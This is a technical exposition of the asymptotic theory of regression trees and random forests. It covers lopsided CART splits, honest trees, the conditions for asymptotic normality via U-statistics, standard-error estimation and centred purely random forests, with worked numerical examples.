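The factor e comes from a short calculation. Take a single input, and fix the level that the whole path stays below with probability 1/e. A stretch that occupies a share c of the scale stays below that level with probability e^(−c), and the rest of the path with probability e^(−(1−c)). If the two parts are independent, the path exceeds the level inside the stretch and nowhere else with probability

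(1 − e^(−c)) e^(−(1−c)) = (e^c − 1)/e ≥ c/e.

In that event the CART rule splits inside the stretch. Positions between n^a and n^b occupy a share c = (b − a)/2, which gives the theorem's bound for one input. This calculation uses only one level. Counting every possible level would give c, so the true probability is probably about e times the bound, or roughly 50% in the example instead of 18%.

### What lopsided splits do to the largest error

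The main theorems concern causal trees, which estimate treatment effects. Suppose an experimenter treats each person with probability ξ, and let D be 1 for treated people and 0 for the others. The transformed outcome

Y (D − ξ) / (ξ(1 − ξ))

has a mean equal to the treatment effect at every x. A CART tree grown on transformed outcomes is thus an ordinary regression tree whose regression function m is the effect. Cattaneo and colleagues also cover trees that compare the treated and untreated averages in each cell, with two different splitting rules.

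They assume that the effect is the same for everybody. This case is favourable for the tree, because averaging a constant function over a cell introduces no bias. A lower bound on the error in this case is also a lower bound on the worst-case error over any smoothness class, because every such class contains the constant functions.

For ordinary regression, the theorem states that for every b between 0 and 1,

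lim inf (n → ∞) P( sup over x of |m̂(x) − m(x)| ≥ σ n^(−b/2) √(2 log log n) ) ≥ b/e,

up to a factor inside the square root that approaches 1. The reason is that the average on a side with i observations is off by about |Z_i| σ/√i, and the CART rule has selected the largest |Z_i|. For a million observations the formula gives these values:

| Exponent b | Smaller side holds at most | Limiting probability at least | Largest error at least |
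|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.15σ |
| 0.25 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.41σ |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.07σ |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 0.28 | 0.013σ |

A tree that never split would predict the overall average and be off by about 0.001σ everywhere.

The probabilities in the table do not shrink as n grows, so the largest error cannot be of order n^(−r) for any r > 0. For r below 1/2, this follows by taking b = 2r. But the theorem does not prove that the largest error stays away from zero. If we roughly assume that the split is equally likely to fall anywhere on the log-odds scale, the chance that a single split produces an error above 0.1σ somewhere is about one half at a million observations and about one quarter at a trillion. The tree converges uniformly in this case, but slowly.

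Further splits do not remove the error on the small side of the first split. The average there is a weighted average of the averages in the cells that later splits create, so at least one of those cells has an error at least as large. The same argument applies to any pruned tree that keeps the first split. For causal trees that compare treated and untreated averages, the proof also needs a limit on depth, because the share of treated people varies from cell to cell.

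Every split creates a new edge, and Cattaneo and colleagues note that large errors can occur across the whole input space, not only at its border. They also note that functions with several flat pieces cause similar problems. Even a sloping function is nearly flat inside a small enough cell. Suppose m(x) = 2x, with a million observations and noise of standard deviation 1. In a cell of width h, which holds 1,000,000 h observations, splitting at the middle reduces the squared error by an average of h²/4 per observation. The total reduction is 250,000 h³, which shrinks to the size of the largest reduction that noise alone produces when h is about 0.026. Below that width, noise largely determines where the next split goes, although the cell still holds about 26,000 observations.

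### Honest trees

The average on the small side of the split is unreliable because it uses few observations and because the split was selected for making that average extreme. An honest tree removes the second problem by choosing its splits without the outcomes it later averages. Usually one part of the data is used to choose the splits and another to compute the averages. Given the cells, each average is then an ordinary average of independent outcomes, and its expected value is the mean of m over the observations in the cell. This is why honesty is a standard assumption in limit theorems for forests.

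Honesty does not change where the splits fall. If the data used for splitting have 1,000 observations on the small side, an equally large second sample used for averaging has about 1,000 there too. Their average is typically off by one standard error instead of 2.3, but the standard error is still 0.03σ. The theorem of Cattaneo and colleagues for honest trees therefore has the same form, except that the error loses the factor √(log log n). The error is then of order n^(−b/2), with a limiting probability of at least a constant times b.

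Holding back half of the data also makes the splits less precise. According to *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025), honest estimation, the default in many software packages, can make estimates of individual treatment effects less accurate when the effects vary substantially and the data set is large enough to detect the variation. Honesty lowers the variance of the estimates but raises their bias, because a tree built on less data captures fewer of the real differences between people.

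### The average error in the same setting

For the same trees, with depth at most K, the expected squared average error is at most a constant times

2^K log⁴(n) log(nd) / n

without honesty, and a constant times 2^K log⁵(n)/n with it. At fixed depth both bounds shrink like 1/n apart from logarithms.

A cell with i of the n observations covers about i/n of the input distribution, and its squared error is about Z_i² σ²/i. Multiplying the two gives the cell's contribution to the average squared error, Z_i² σ²/n, in which i cancels. For the same |Z_i|, a cell with four observations adds no more to the average error than a cell with half the sample, although its prediction is far worse. With a million observations and |Z_i| = 2.3, each cell adds about 0.000005σ².

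The logarithms make the bounds useless at realistic sample sizes. With one split, two inputs and a million observations, the first expression exceeds 1. The calculation above suggests that the real average error is much smaller, so the bounds matter mainly as proof that the average error goes to zero at nearly the best possible rate.

### Deeper trees that reuse the inputs

Cattaneo and colleagues also study trees that choose splits using one set of outcomes and compute averages using a fresh set measured at the same inputs. They report that these trees are uniformly inconsistent once their depth is at least of order log log n, which is only about 2.6 for a million observations.

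A rough calculation shows why so few splits are enough. A lopsided split leaves about n^U observations on the smaller side, where U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Splitting that side in the same way leaves about n^(U₁U₂). Each such split divides the logarithm of the cell's size by a factor that is typically about e, so after log log n splits the cell holds only a handful of observations, whatever n is. The average of a handful of fresh outcomes does not become accurate as n grows. Reusing the inputs ensures that the cell has outcomes to average. The June 2026 revision of the paper drops this result and keeps only the theorems for trees with and without honesty.

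### Simulations

To see the effect in finite samples, they simulated 1,000 observations with two uniformly distributed inputs, no treatment effect and normal noise of standard deviation 1. They grew causal trees of depths 1 to 5 under each of the three methods, with and without honesty, and repeated this 2,000 times. For every method and depth, the root mean squared error was smallest near the centre of the input square and rose towards its border. The error also increased with depth at every input, because deeper trees have more edges.

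They repeated the exercise with data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised evaluation of job training in the United States. They shuffled the inputs within the treated and untreated groups, which removed any real link between inputs and outcomes but kept the inputs' uneven distribution. The error again rose where observations were sparse.

These small cells also make confidence intervals unreliable. The distribution of an average of four outcomes keeps much of the shape of the noise distribution, and four outcomes give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The usual 95% interval can therefore have the wrong coverage at inputs in such cells, even when the tree is honest and m is constant.

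### Do forests inherit the problem?

The theorems concern single trees, so they do not show that forests fail. Averaging over trees can remove much of the variance that a small cell causes. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022), an earlier manuscript that the newer paper supersedes, argued that subsampling and the random choice of candidate inputs make forests nearly optimal in the constant-function setting, though they add two tuning parameters and make the model harder to interpret. The newer paper contains no theorem about forests.

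For honest trees with a constant m, a short argument shows how subsampling helps. Suppose a forest averages the trees grown on all possible subsamples of size s, and no cell is empty when the trees compute their averages. An honest tree's variance at x is at most σ², even if the cell of x holds a single observation. By a classical inequality of Hoeffding, averaging over all subsamples reduces the variance to at most s/n times that of one tree, so the forest's standard error is at most

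σ √(s/n)

at every x. With a million observations and subsamples of 1,000, that is 0.03σ, even if every tree isolates x in a cell of its own. This argument bounds the error at each input separately, and it says nothing about bias, which is zero here only because m is constant.

### The case for lopsided splits, and the cost of preventing them

In a deep tree, a lopsided split can be the least harmful way to split on noise. If only one input matters, Breiman's default of trying a third of the inputs at each split leaves about two thirds of the cells without a useful candidate, so those cells must split on an irrelevant input. Ten even splits on irrelevant inputs reduce a million observations to about 1,000 per cell. Ten that each cut off 1% leave about 904,000 in the main cell, where later splits can still find the signal. Lopsided splits therefore help the average error, but predictions in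 the small pieces remain poor because those pieces soon reach the minimum cell size and the tree stops splitting them.

Software usually limits the damage with a minimum cell size, but often a small, fixed one. The R package causalTree, for example, requires by default only two treated and two untreated observations per cell. Because this minimum does not grow with n, nothing forces the error in the smallest cells to shrink. For a constant m and normal noise, a minimum size k that grows faster than log n does guarantee uniform convergence with a fixed number of inputs. Rectangular cells can pick out at most about n^(2d) different groups of observations, so with high probability the largest error is at most about

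σ √(4d log n / k).

With two inputs, a million observations and k = 10,000, this is 0.1σ.

If m varies, the larger cells can cause bias. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 1 on the 1,000 people with the lowest values of one input and no effect on the other 999,000. A single CART split could isolate this group. But if every cell must contain at least 10,000 people, any cell that contains the group also contains at least 9,000 people who do not benefit, so the expected prediction for the group is at most 0.1.

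Growing only α-regular trees, in which every split meets Wager and Walther's minimum fraction α, also rules out the lopsided splits behind these theorems. Such a tree can still isolate the group, but with α = 0.2 it needs at least five successive splits on the right input, and each further split is another chance to choose an irrelevant input because of noise.

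## Which changes make a random forest asymptotically normal?

The main proofs of asymptotic normality replace Breiman's bootstrap with subsamples that are much smaller than the data. Subsampling makes the forest's prediction approximately normal around its own mean. To centre the distribution on m(x), Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, also require honest trees whose splits are balanced and spread over all inputs.

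### The forest as a U-statistic

Any two bootstrap samples share many observations, which is why the fully grown forest with one input kept a variance of 0.46σ². If each tree instead uses s observations drawn without replacement, and s/n goes to zero, two trees share only a small fraction of their observations and their errors largely cancel when averaged.

Let Z_i = (X_i, Y_i) be one observation and T(x; Z_1, …, Z_s) a tree's prediction at x, averaged over the tree's own random choices, such as its candidate inputs. The forest that uses every possible subsample is

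m̂(x) = average of T(x; Z_i₁, …, Z_i_s) over all subsamples of size s.

A U-statistic is the average of one function over all subsamples of a given size s. For example, the sample variance is the average of (Y_i − Y_j)²/2 over all pairs. Hoeffding proved in 1948 that U-statistics are asymptotically normal when s is fixed. In a forest, s must grow with n, because the cells of a tree grown on a fixed number of observations never shrink. Mentch and Hooker (2015), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, used the U-statistic form to derive a limit theorem for forests with growing s.

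### The Hájek projection

The ordinary central limit theorem needs a sum of independent terms, and overlapping trees are not independent. The proof therefore approximates the forest by such a sum. Let

T₁(Z_i) = E[T | Z_i] − E[T]

be the change in a tree's expected prediction when one of its observations is known. The Hájek projection of the forest is

E m̂(x) + (s/n) Σ T₁(Z_i),

where the sum runs over all n observations. Its terms are independent, and its variance is s²V₁/n, where V₁ is the variance of T₁.

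It remains to show that the projection is close to the forest. The variance V of a single tree splits exactly into a part due to single observations, which equals sV₁, a part due to interactions between pairs, a part due to triples, and so on. Averaging over all subsamples multiplies the part due to groups of j observations by at most (s/n)^j, roughly the chance that another subsample contains the same group. The difference between forest and projection thus has variance at most (s/n)²V. Relative to the variance of the projection, that is at most

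(s/n) × V/(sV₁).

Under mild conditions on the tails, a random forest has the same normal limit as its projection if the variance of the difference between them becomes negligible relative to the variance of the projection. Whether this happens depends on sV₁/V, the share of a tree's variance that single observations account for.

Suppose, for example, that m = 0 and each tree is a nearest-neighbour tree, which predicts at x the outcome of the nearest observation in its subsample. If an observation has outcome y and a share p of the inputs lies closer to x, it is the nearest of s with probability (1 − p)^(s−1), so T₁ = y(1 − p)^(s−1). Since p is uniformly distributed, V₁ = σ²/(2s − 1), and the separate effects of the s observations add up to about half of the tree's variance σ². With a million observations and subsamples of 1,000, the projection has variance 0.0005σ² and the remainder at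 most 0.000001σ², so the forest's standard error is about 0.022σ.

### How large the subsamples may be

Mentch and Hooker's theorem requires s/√n to go to zero and V₁ not to go to zero. Peng, Coleman and Mentch (2022), in *Rates of convergence for random forests via generalized U-statistics*, point out that the condition on V₁ fails as s grows if V is bounded. Single observations cannot account for more than the whole variance, so V₁ is at most V/s, which then goes to zero. Since the theorem also assumes bounded second moments, as stated it covers only subsamples of bounded size. Peng and colleagues note that a small change fixes this by requiring (s²/n) × V/(sV₁) to go to zero, though subsamples must still be smaller than √n.

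Mentch and Hooker centre their limit on E m̂(x), as they state. Wager and Athey show with an example why this result cannot give confidence intervals for m(x). In the example, m(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| and x is the corner (0, 0). An honest forest's bias there is of order 1/√s and its standard error is of order √(s/n). The ratio of bias to standard error is therefore of order √n/s, which goes to infinity if s grows more slowly than √n. If both constants are 1, then n = 1,000,000 and s = 500 give a bias of two standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval covers m(x) about 48% of the time.

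Peng and colleagues prove normality under the weaker condition derived above, that (s/n) × V/(sV₁) goes to zero. If single observations account for a constant share of the variance, s may be any size that is negligible compared with n. Their theorem also covers forests with a finite number of trees B, whose variance is

s²V₁/n + V/B.

In the nearest-neighbour example, the usual 500 trees add 0.002σ² of variance, which is four times the sampling variance. At least several thousand trees are needed to make this added variance small.

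For honest trees with between k and 2k − 1 observations in each final cell, Wager and Athey prove that the share sV₁/V is at least a constant divided by (log s)^d. Peng and colleagues prove a bound with (log s)^(2d−2) in place of (log s)^d, without any condition on the balance of the splits. In both proofs, honesty makes the weight that a tree puts on an observation independent of its outcome, given the inputs, so an observation's influence depends on how predictable its weight is. Only observations with few others in the rectangle between them and x can share a final cell with x, and their expected number grows like (log s)^(d−1). The more of these observations there are, the harder it is to predict from one observation alone whether the tree will use it.

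These logarithms do not matter in the limit, but their effect is large in practice. With ten uniform inputs and subsamples of 828,000, Wager and Athey's lower bound on the share is less than one billionth. The bound on the remainder is then about a billion times the variance of the projection. At the smallest κ that their theorem allows for ten inputs, the bound on the remainder would fall below that variance only for sample sizes of about 10^2,600. The true share is probably much larger. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, the ratio V/(sV₁) is well behaved, including for CART trees.

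Peng and colleagues also bound the speed of convergence. For a forest over all subsamples, the largest gap between the distribution function of the standardised error and the normal one is at most

6.1 E|T₁|³/(√n V₁^(3/2)) + (1 + √2) √((s/n)(V/(sV₁) − 1)).

In the nearest-neighbour example with normal noise, the bound is about 11.6√(s/n), or 0.37 for subsamples of 1,000 out of a million. The real gap is almost zero, because the forest is a weighted average of normal outcomes with fixed weights. So the bound is more useful for the order of the error, √(s/n), than for its size.

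### Making the bias negligible

Wager and Athey's theorem for regression assumes that the inputs are independent and uniform, that m and E[Y² | X = x] have bounded slope, and that the noise has slightly more than two moments. They note that a density bounded away from zero and infinity would also do. The trees must be honest and α-regular with α ≤ 0.2, and must stop at cells with k to 2k − 1 observations, where k is fixed. At every split, each input must also have a probability of at least π/d of being the one the tree splits on, for some π between 0 and 1. Then (m̂(x) − m(x))/se(x) approaches the standard normal distribution at each fixed x, provided that s is of order n^κ with

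1 − (1 + (d/π) × log(1/α)/log(1/(1 − α)))^(−1) < κ < 1.

The lower limit on κ comes from the bias. By honesty and the bounded slope, the bias is at most a multiple of the expected diameter of the cell containing x. An α-regular tree needs at least about log s/log(1/α) splits to reduce s observations to a handful, and at least a share π/d of these splits falls on each input on average. Each of them shortens the cell along that input by a factor of about 1 − α or smaller. After allowing for bad luck in the choice of inputs, the bias is of order s^(−e), where

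e = (π/2d) × log(1/(1 − α))/log(1/α).

The standard error is of order √(s/n), up to logarithmic factors, and it begins to exceed the bias at the limit on κ.

With ten inputs and the most favourable values the theorem allows, α = 0.2 and π = 1, the ratio of logarithms is 1.609/0.223 = 7.21, so κ must exceed 1 − 1/73.1 ≈ 0.986. A million observations then require subsamples of about 828,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the standard error shrinks like n^(−(1−κ)/2) = n^(−0.0068). For a million observations this factor is 0.91, a reduction of about 9%.

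| Inputs d | κ must exceed | Subsample size at n = 1,000,000 | Reduction in standard error by n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 186,000 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.935 | 408,000 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.973 | 689,000 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.986 | 828,000 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.993 | 909,000 | 5% |

With ten inputs, halving the standard error takes about 10^44 times as much data, compared with 4,096 times at the minimax rate. Part of the gap arises because the proof counts splits as if the cell always kept the smaller share α, but measures their effect as if it always kept the larger share 1 − α. These two worst cases cannot occur together. Wager and Athey expect that assuming m depends on only a few inputs would lower the limit.

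Setting π = 1 is also a strong requirement, because the tree must then choose every splitting input uniformly at random and can use the data only to set the thresholds. If the tree instead uses the data to choose the input at half of the splits (π = 0.5), the limit for ten inputs rises to 0.993.

### Coverage in simulations

Wager and Athey tested their intervals on causal forests, which estimate treatment effects and satisfy a similar theorem. In their first design, the treatment effect was zero everywhere, but the chance of treatment and the average outcome both varied with the first input. With 500 observations and subsamples of 50, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect 95% of the time with 2 inputs, 94% with 10, 88% with 20 and 85% with 30.

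In two other designs, the effect depended only on the first two inputs. One had a smooth effect and used 5,000 observations with subsamples of 2,500. The other had an effect with a sharper peak in one corner and used 10,000 observations with subsamples of 2,000.

| Inputs d | Coverage, smooth effect | Coverage, sharper peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 84% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% |
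| 6 | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 90% | 73% |

The forests stayed accurate on average as inputs were added, with a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.04, but coverage fell because the forests flattened the peak, which biased their estimates. When the effect depended on six of the twelve inputs, coverage was 59%.

All of these subsamples are smaller than the theorem suggests. For 10,000 observations, n^κ with κ at its lower limit is about 5,500 with two inputs and 8,500 with eight, but Wager and Athey used 2,000. Larger subsamples improved coverage in their tests. With the smooth effect, eight inputs and 10,000 observations, coverage rose from 56% for subsamples of 1,000 to 91% for subsamples of 6,667.

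### Estimating the standard error

To estimate se(x), Wager and Athey use the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how strongly the trees' predictions depend on the presence of each observation. Let T_b be the prediction of tree b, and let N_ib be 1 if the tree's subsample contains observation i and 0 otherwise. The estimated variance is

n(n − 1)/(n − s)² × Σ_i Cov(T_b, N_ib)²,

where the covariance is taken over the trees of the forest. Observation i contributes much if trees that contain it predict differently from trees that do not. The calculation requires no new trees. Wager and Athey prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true variance approaches 1 under the conditions of their theorem.

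The factor in front corrects for sampling without replacement. It makes the estimate exactly unbiased when the trees have no splits and the forest is the sample mean. The factor tends to 1 in the limit, but it is about 34 for subsamples of 828,000 out of a million, so at these sizes most of the estimate comes from the correction.

A reliable standard error requires more trees than a stable prediction. Peng and colleagues report that a closely related estimator is consistent if n/(B s V₁) goes to zero. In the nearest-neighbour example sV₁ = σ²/2, so this condition requires B to be much larger than 2n, which is two million trees. For a stable prediction, B only has to be much larger than 2n/s = 2,000.

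Another method gives an unbiased estimate of the forest's variance, which equals the variance of a tree over independent data sets minus the expected variance among trees grown on the same data. *Confidence Band Estimation for Survival Random Forests* (2022) describes a sampling scheme that estimates the first term from pairs of trees that share no observations. Such pairs exist only if the subsample size s is at most n/2. With ten inputs, subsamples at the lower limit of Wager and Athey's theorem meet this condition only when n exceeds about 10^22.

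Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu (2025), in *Empirical Likelihood for Random Forests and Ensembles*, avoid a separate variance estimate. For each observation i they compute a pseudo-value, n times the forest's prediction minus n − 1 times the average prediction of the trees built without i. To test a candidate value θ, they find the weights on the observations that make the weighted average of the pseudo-values equal θ and are as close to equal as possible. They reject θ if these weights are too unequal, using a threshold from a chi-squared distribution. The interval of values not rejected can be asymmetric, and it contains no negative values if the quantity can only be positive. With too few trees the interval covers the true value too often, so they add a correction that restores the right coverage. For honest forests, they use Wager and Athey's bound on the bias to centre the interval on m(x).

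### Several inputs at once

Comparing two groups of people requires the joint distribution of the estimates at two inputs, x and x′. *Asymptotic Normality for Multivariate Random Forest Estimators* (Li, 2020) proves that the estimates at several fixed inputs are jointly normal and independent in the limit, so the variance of m̂(x) − m̂(x′) is approximately the sum of the two variances. The covariance vanishes because two fixed inputs rarely share a cell in a deep tree. Li assumes honest, α-regular trees that choose thresholds from a finite list fixed in advance and cycle through the input variables at randomly selected splits. In finite samples, neighbouring inputs share cells, and treating their estimates as independent gives the wrong standard error for the difference.

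Intervals that hold at many inputs at once need more. *Randomized incomplete U-statistics in high dimensions* (2017) named simultaneous bands for forests as a topic for future research. Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Order-Explicit Linearization of High-Dimensional U-Statistics*, supplied the central step. For bounded outcomes and q inputs, they prove that the largest difference between the forest and its Hájek projection is at most of order

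(s/n) log²(qn)

with high probability. If single observations account for a constant share of a tree's variance, the q estimates are then jointly close to normal when s log⁵(qn)/n goes to zero. Earlier results of this kind required s to be smaller than n^(1/3), while the forests need s to grow faster than n^(d/(d+c)), for some constant c, to be consistent. Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis use the result to justify simultaneous intervals based on a half-sample bootstrap, which recomputes the estimates on random halves of the data.

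The number of inputs q can grow quickly because it enters the condition only through a logarithm, so the inputs can form a fine grid. The intervals still don't bound m between the grid points unless the researcher knows a bound on its slope. The condition is also asymptotic. For 1,000 inputs and a million observations, log⁵(qn) is about 3.8 million, so the bound on the error of the normal approximation is uninformative for any subsample size.

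Uniform convergence can be proved without a limiting distribution. Bladt and Lemvig (2026), in *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, prove it for single honest trees with arguments from kernel regression. They assume that m and the density of the inputs have bounded slope, and that the outcomes are bounded. The widest cell must shrink in every direction, and the volume v of the smallest cell must satisfy

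v√n → ∞.

In a sample of a million, every cell must therefore hold many more than about 1,000 observations. The average of any fixed number of such trees also converges uniformly. For a constant m, the previous section's simple argument needed cells of only slightly more than log n observations, so the √n requirement probably reflects the method of proof. Bladt and Lemvig give no rate. Their cells must also hold far more than the handful of observations that Wager and Athey's theorem prescribes, so no single cell size satisfies both theorems.

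### CART splits and α-regularity

The CART rule does not produce α-regular trees, even when the signal is strong. Suppose the inputs are uniform, and m(x) = 1 if x₁ > 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A split at 0.1 separates the two levels and reduces the squared error by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09 per observation. With α = 0.2, the best permitted split is at 0.2. The left side then averages 0.5 and the right side 1, so the reduction is only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04. With enough data, the CART rule almost surely chooses the split at 0.1, which violates α-regularity.

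The same problem arises if a steep ramp, from 0 at x₁ = 0.09 to 1 at x₁ = 0.11, replaces the jump to satisfy Wager and Athey's assumption of a bounded slope. The best split lies on the ramp and still leaves about a tenth of the observations on one side. Choosing α = 0.05 would permit this split, but it would raise the lower limit on κ for ten inputs to 0.998. For any fixed α, the best split violates the condition again if the step is close enough to the edge.

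For this function, requiring balanced splits does little harm, because the tree can split at 0.2 and then at 0.1. But the theorem does not apply to the trees that standard software grows. CART splits are even more lopsided where m is flat. By the log-odds calculation in the previous section, about nine in ten first splits on pure noise would violate α = 0.2 at a million observations.

### What honesty costs

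Wager and Athey regard honesty as the largest difference between their forests and those in common use. The case for honesty rests on an example and a simulation. Wager (2014, *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests*) observes that a dishonest tree could predict 1 at x whenever any observation with outcome 1 could share a cell with x. The number of such observations grows with n, so the prediction could be 1 almost always, however rare that outcome is. No theorem can therefore cover all dishonest trees.

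CART trees are not designed to be this biased, but they show a milder version of the bias. Wager simulated a million observations with two inputs and an outcome that equalled 1 with probability 1% everywhere. A CART forest grown on subsamples of 1,000 predicted 3.5% at the corner (0, 0). CART chooses splits that separate the rare outcomes from the rest, which puts the rare outcomes in small cells at the edges. In a similar experiment with ten inputs, Wager and Athey found that the CART forest's bias at the corner far exceeded the sampling error and grew with n, while honest forests were unbiased. Both simulations concern corners, so they do not show that CART forests are biased at a typical input.

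Honesty can make forests less accurate. *Honesty in Causal Forests* found, across 7,500 benchmark datasets, that honest forests can need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests that use the same outcomes to choose splits and estimate effects. To see why, suppose that a single binary input determines whether treatment helps or harms by an amount θ, and a tree makes one split. An honest tree estimates the effect without bias if it splits on the right input, but it has less data for finding that input. A tree that uses all the data for both steps exaggerates the effect a little but finds the right input more often, and its overall bias is smaller in this example.

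Wager and Athey reply that a forest wastes less data than a single honest tree. The forest divides each subsample separately, so every observation helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate averages in others. In their comparison, with eight inputs and 5,000 observations, honest and CART forests were about equally accurate at their best settings. The honest forest was accurate over a wide range of minimum cell sizes, including 1, but the CART forest needed cells of about 64 observations, far more than common defaults.

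The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company that wants the most accurate predictions can compare both versions on its own data, and the 27% is a reason to do so. For a researcher who wants an interval for m(x), honesty is the only option with a proof, and a forest that is more accurate on average helps little if the size of its bias is unknown.

### The missing theorem for CART forests

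Honest forests that choose their splits by the CART rule, without balance conditions, are asymptotically normal around their own mean if the final cells hold between k and 2k − 1 of the observations used for averaging. This follows from the bound by Peng and colleagues on the share sV₁/V, which does not depend on balance. However, there is no proof that the bias of these forests is small compared with the standard error. Wager and Athey prove this for their forests using cells that shrink along every input, which CART splits do not guarantee. A proof for CART would have to show that the cell containing x shrinks at a known speed in the directions in which m varies. The consistency theorems for CART control this only on average over x, not at a particular x, and only for functions in which greedy splits find the signal.

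If the trees also reuse their outcomes, as Breiman's do, even normality around the forest's own mean is unproved. Peng and colleagues' theorem would apply if single observations accounted for a large enough share of a CART tree's variance. Their simulations suggest that single observations do, but they call the calculation for such trees quite challenging. Given the bias in Wager's simulation, the forest is probably not asymptotically normal around m(x) at the corners when the final cells hold one observation. Letting the cells grow with n removes that bias in the limit, since Wager and Walther proved that such CART trees are consistent under fairly weak conditions. However, their bound on the bias shrinks more slowly than the forest's standard error, so it cannot justify a confidence interval. A limit theorem for Breiman's forest would need a sharper bound for trees with growing cells, at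 inputs away from the edges, and nobody has published one.

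## What can be proved when the splits ignore the data?

Results about CART forests are hard to prove because the outcomes in a cell also determine the cell's borders. A purely random forest draws the cells of every tree without using the data, then uses the data only to average the outcomes in each cell. It is therefore honest without dividing the sample.

The proofs are easier because the prediction is a weighted average with weights that do not depend on the outcomes,

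m̂(x) = Σ w_i(x) Y_i.

In a single tree, an observation has weight 1/N if it is one of the N observations in the cell of x, and weight 0 otherwise. The forest's weight w_i(x) is the average of these over all trees. If no cell is empty, the weights sum to 1 and the error splits exactly into two parts:

m̂(x) − m(x) = Σ w_i(x) (m(X_i) − m(x)) + Σ w_i(x) ε_i.

Given the inputs and the cells, the first sum is a fixed number, the bias. The second sum has independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is σ² Σ w_i(x)² if the noise has constant variance σ². This sum is approximately normal as long as no single weight dominates. The bias depends on how wide the cells are, and the variance depends on how much the cells of different trees overlap.

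### Centred forests and their thin cells

Breiman proposed the simplest version, the centred forest, in a 2004 technical report. Each tree starts with the unit cube as its only cell. In each of K rounds, the algorithm picks an input at random for each cell and splits the cell at its midpoint along that input. This produces 2^K cells of equal volume.

With uniform inputs, each cell holds about n/2^K observations, so a single tree has variance of about σ² 2^K/n. Averaging lowers this because the cells that contain x in two trees overlap only partly. If ρ is the expected share of one cell that also lies in the other, a large forest has variance of about ρσ² 2^K/n. With two inputs and K = 10, ρ is 0.42. For a million observations, the forest's standard error is 0.021σ, compared with 0.032σ for a single tree.

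The bias shrinks slowly because the cells have equal volumes but very different shapes. With ten inputs and ten rounds, a cell has been split on any given input once on average, but with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, it has never been split on that input and spans its whole range. If the cells were cubes, ten further rounds would halve every side and cut the squared bias to 25% of its value. In a single centred tree, they cut it only to about 46%. In the forest, they cut it to 36%, because the errors of different trees partly cancel before squaring.

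The trees' biases cannot cancel completely, because all trees cut each input at the same places. At x₁ = 0.1, for example, the cells that have split on x₁ zero, one or two times have their centres at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. All three centres are to the right of 0.1, so each cell averages over points that are, on average, too far to the right.

Klusowski (2018), in *Sharp Analysis of a Simple Model for Random Forests*, turned this into a proof that the forest misses the minimax rate. The squared bias is at most of order (1 − 1/(2d))^(2K) for every function with bounded slope. For linear functions with a nonzero slope it is no smaller than that, up to logarithmic factors. The variance is of order 2^K/n, again up to logarithms. The best choice of K makes the two equal, which gives a squared average error of order n^(−r) with

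r = 2 log(1 − 1/(2d)) / (2 log(1 − 1/(2d)) − log 2).

The minimax exponent for functions with bounded slope is 2/(d + 2). The two exponents are equal when there is one input and differ when there are two or more. For each exponent, the table shows how many times larger the sample must be to halve the root average error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Inputs d | Centred forest | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
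| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 16 |
| 5 | 380 | 128 |
| 10 | 47,000 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 700 million | 4.2 million |

Klusowski proves that the forest's expected squared error goes to zero at almost every x if K grows without bound, 2^K/n goes to zero, and m is square-integrable. The function m need not be continuous or bounded. The theorems of Scornet and colleagues for CART forests do not cover convergence at a fixed x.

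The cells have to be large for the error to shrink quickly. Klusowski quotes a lower bound that Lin and Jeon proved in 2006 for all forests whose splits ignore the data, when the inputs are uniform. If no cell holds more than w observations, the variance is at least a constant times σ²/(w (log n)^(d−1)). With Breiman's default of fewer than five observations per cell, the error therefore shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log n.

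A centred forest is also asymptotically normal. Mayala, Scornet and colleagues prove this around m(x) itself in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* (2025), and they give an explicit formula for the limiting variance. Their theorem covers outcomes of 0 or 1, uniform inputs, m with bounded slope, at least two inputs and infinitely many trees. The number of cells must grow faster than n^b for the bias to be negligible, where b = d log 2/(1 + d log 2), which is 0.58 for two inputs and 0.87 for ten. With ten inputs and a million observations, n^b is about 175,000, which leaves about six observations per cell. The theorem also requires the number of observations per cell to grow faster than the tree depth K, which is already 17 here. It therefore offers little guidance for ten inputs at that sample size.

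### Balancing the splits

Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025), in *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests*, fix the problem of thin cells by changing how the algorithm picks inputs. They use the Ehrenfest model, which physicists use to describe how particles spread between containers. Each input has a container, and all containers start with the same number of particles. In every round, the algorithm draws one particle at random, splits the cell on the input whose container held it, and moves the particle to another container. This makes an input that has just been split less likely to be chosen again. Another rule stops a container from receiving particles when its input is too far ahead.

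As a result, every cell of every tree has K/d splits on each input, up to a constant that does not depend on K. The widest side of any cell is at most of order 2^(−K/d), as for cubes. For β ≤ 1 the forest therefore reaches the minimax rate in the same way as a histogram with cubic bins, with 2^K of order n^(d/(2β+d)). For the largest error over all x, Neumeyer and colleagues prove the rate

(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)),

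which matches Stone's uniform rate. The subsamples may contain any fixed share of the data below 100%, and the noise needs enough finite moments.

They also prove that both kinds of centred forest are asymptotically normal at each x. The variance is σ²Ψ(x)/n, where

Ψ(x) = E[k(x, X)²], and k(x, z) = E[1{z lies in the cell of x}/P(cell of x)].

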